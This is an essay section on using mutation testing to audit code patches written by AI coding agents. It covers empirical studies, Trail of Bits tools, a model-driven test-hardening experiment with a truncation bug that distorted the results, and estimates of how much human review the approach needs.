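Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues followed 2,806 mutants through code review (*Please fix this mutant*, 2023). Developers changed the code or tests so that 38% of the mutants no longer survived, and this rose to 60% for mutants that a reviewer had asked them to fix. In 27 of 60 cases where such a request was left unresolved, the developer had argued that the test was not worth adding. In a few others, an existing test already caught the mutant, but the system had not run that test because it was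 a large browser test.

Mutants that deleted code sometimes led to a discussion about whether the code was needed. The author would explain a project rule that the reviewer did not know, and the documentation improved as a result. Such discussions turn an implicit specification into a written one, but only if the author knows the rule. An agent that wrote the change may only be guessing at the reason.

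Newer evidence, on a much smaller scale, comes from Bitcoin Core. The developer behind its weekly runs also tried mutants on eight pull requests, checking each surviving mutant by hand before reporting it. The developer reported one mutant on each of four pull requests, and the author dealt with it every time. That response is encouraging, but the hand checking took a lot of time.

### Trail of Bits' tools for agents

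*Mutation testing for the agentic era*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2026, announces two tools designed for coding agents to use. MuTON handles the languages of the TON blockchain and is built on mewt, which also supports Solidity, Rust and Go. The company's motivating case is Arkis, a financial protocol in which mutation testing had found a vulnerability that would have let attackers drain funds. Coverage measurements had not revealed it. The announcement mentions the case only in passing, so it shows that such a gap can have serious consequences but not how often that happens.

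Both tools save results in a database, so an agent can stop a long run, resume it later and read only the surviving mutants it needs. They can also run a few fast tests first, then run the full suite only on the mutants that survive. A separate set of instructions helps an agent time the test suite and choose suitable settings.

The tools follow an earlier one from the company, which tried the most drastic mutants first. That tool replaced a statement with an error, then deleted the statement, then tried small changes such as swapping an operator. If a drastic mutant survived, the tool skipped the milder ones on that line. For line 5 of the refund function, the error would make the first test fail, but the deletion would survive, so the tool could skip the smaller changes. This order suits an audit because it tries deletions early.

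### Writing tests for named survivors

A model can do much of the work of writing the missing tests. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) measured how much, using methods made public before the experiment ran. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite for a Python module, and mutmut listed the surviving mutants. The same model then received the list, with the exact change in each mutant, and wrote tests to kill them. The process stopped after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants. Every test had to pass twice on the original code.

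Otterson repeated this five times on each of four modules. On average, the added rounds killed 78% of the mutants that the first suite had missed, with an uncertainty interval of 59% to 93%. The average was 99% for one module and 50% for another, where the survivors involved small numerical tolerances. Some survivors may have been equivalent mutants, which no test can kill, so the true rate for killable mutants may be higher.

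In an earlier experiment on five modules, a complete run cost $0.06 to $1.02 per module. In the later experiment, the added rounds cost about $0.56 per run with Sonnet and $0.10 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which wrote much shorter replies. At these prices, model charges are a small part of the cost of an audit. But four modules, two of them Otterson's own, are limited evidence of how well the method works elsewhere.

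### A false result from cut-off replies

The earlier experiment also compared the two models as writers of the additional tests. The initial analysis found 217 mutants that only GPT killed and none that only Sonnet killed. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, so the probability of such a one-sided result is

p = 2 × (1/2)²¹⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶

The calculation was correct but used faulty data, because the software cut off Sonnet's replies, but not GPT's, at 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then rejected the incomplete tests with a misleading explanation and recorded that they had killed no mutants. After Otterson fixed this and reran the affected cases, only five such mutants remained, all killed by GPT alone, and p rose to 0.0625. One module was dropped from the comparison because its rerun never worked.

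A sceptical reviewer of the finished analysis found the problem, which no automatic check had detected, by asking why those particular rounds kept failing. The later experiment had a higher limit. Sonnet also reached that limit three times, but the software now reported it.

An automated audit can give wrong results if nobody checks it. If a broken setup makes every test fail, every mutant looks killed and the suite gets a perfect score. If the tool never runs the new tests, the mutants they would have killed survive, and someone wastes a day on gaps that do not exist. A low p-value or a high score does not rule out these errors, because both are calculated on the assumption that the recorded results are correct.

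Some of these failures take little extra work to detect. Each run can include an unchanged copy of the program, which must survive, and a mutant that the tests are known to kill, such as the version of the refund function that subtracts the refund. The tool should also count cut-off replies, timeouts and build errors separately from kills and survivals, and stop if there are too many of them. These checks would not find every fault in an audit, so someone outside the process should still read a few complete records now and then.

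### How many questions a day's work would raise

When a deletion mutant survives, a person has to decide whether the check it deletes can be removed. Suppose a team's agents produce 50 patches a day and each decision takes five minutes, in line with the "several minutes" Google's papers give for dealing with a mutant. The number of decisions depends heavily on which surviving mutants the team sends to a person.

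| What a person has to judge | Questions per patch | Questions per day | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every survivor in and around the change | 170 | 8,500 | 708 hours |
| Only as many survivors as Google's system shows | 2.7 | 136 | 11 hours |
| Only patches that fail a newly written test | 0.08 | 4 | 20 minutes |

The 170 comes from Charoosaei and colleagues' results for SciPy. They chose pull requests with incomplete coverage, so an ordinary patch would leave fewer surviving mutants. The 2.7 is Google's average, and using it here assumes that agents' patches resemble its developers' changes. The 0.08 comes from Meta's trial, where tests based on predicted faults caught a change in 7.9% of risky patches. A thoroughly hardened suite would fail more often, especially when the task itself changes behaviour. Filters like those that cut Meta's review load by about 70% would remove some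 of the false alarms.

Even so, judging by the last row, the best way to save attention is to wait before asking a person. Most checks that could be removed without failing a test are never removed. A model can write a test that records what the parent version does, and it needs to ask a person only if a patch makes that test fail. The person then has a real change to judge, such as a repeated refund that used to pay 30 and now pays 60.

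### What a model can decide

Writing these tests is the safest job to delegate, because if a test treats an old bug as correct behavior, the only harm is a false alarm when someone fixes the bug.

Many surviving mutants will still have no test that kills them. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, a model given eight attempts could write a killing test for 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. At SciPy's rate, about 100 of the 170 survivors per patch would remain. Some would be equivalent to the original code, and others would reveal real gaps in the tests. Nobody can read 5,000 of these a day, so a model has to sort them. Trail of Bits estimates that asking an agent to do so gives "80% of the insights for 1% of the manual work", but offers no measurements.

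The model may dismiss a safeguard as clutter, as Google's cache rule would, without any person reviewing the decision. A team can limit this risk by checking a random sample of the dismissed survivors. If a reviewer reads 60 and finds no real gap, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the dismissed survivors are real gaps. At 5,000 dismissals a day, though, 5% would still be 250 missed gaps, so a person should review every survivor that disables a check on payments, access or stored data.

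When a patch removes a check, a model that wrongly decides to keep the check leaves some unnecessary code behind, but one that wrongly accepts the removal may cause errors such as duplicate refunds. A team can therefore let a model send a patch back to have a check restored, but require a person to approve the removal of any safeguard that the task did not mention.

### Judging premise 6

The part of premise 6 about computing mostly holds. If an audit covers only the code around a patch and runs only the tests that reach it, the computing it needs depends more on the size of the patch than on the size of the project. Widely shared code is the main exception, since almost every test may reach it.

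Reviewers can't keep up if they have to judge every surviving mutant. They can if they see only patches that fail a test and a short list of untested safeguards, but their work still grows with the number of patches. A team whose agents produce ten times as many patches will have roughly ten times as many questions to answer with the same number of people. It will then have to choose which safeguards people review and accept that a model's mistakes about the others may go unnoticed.
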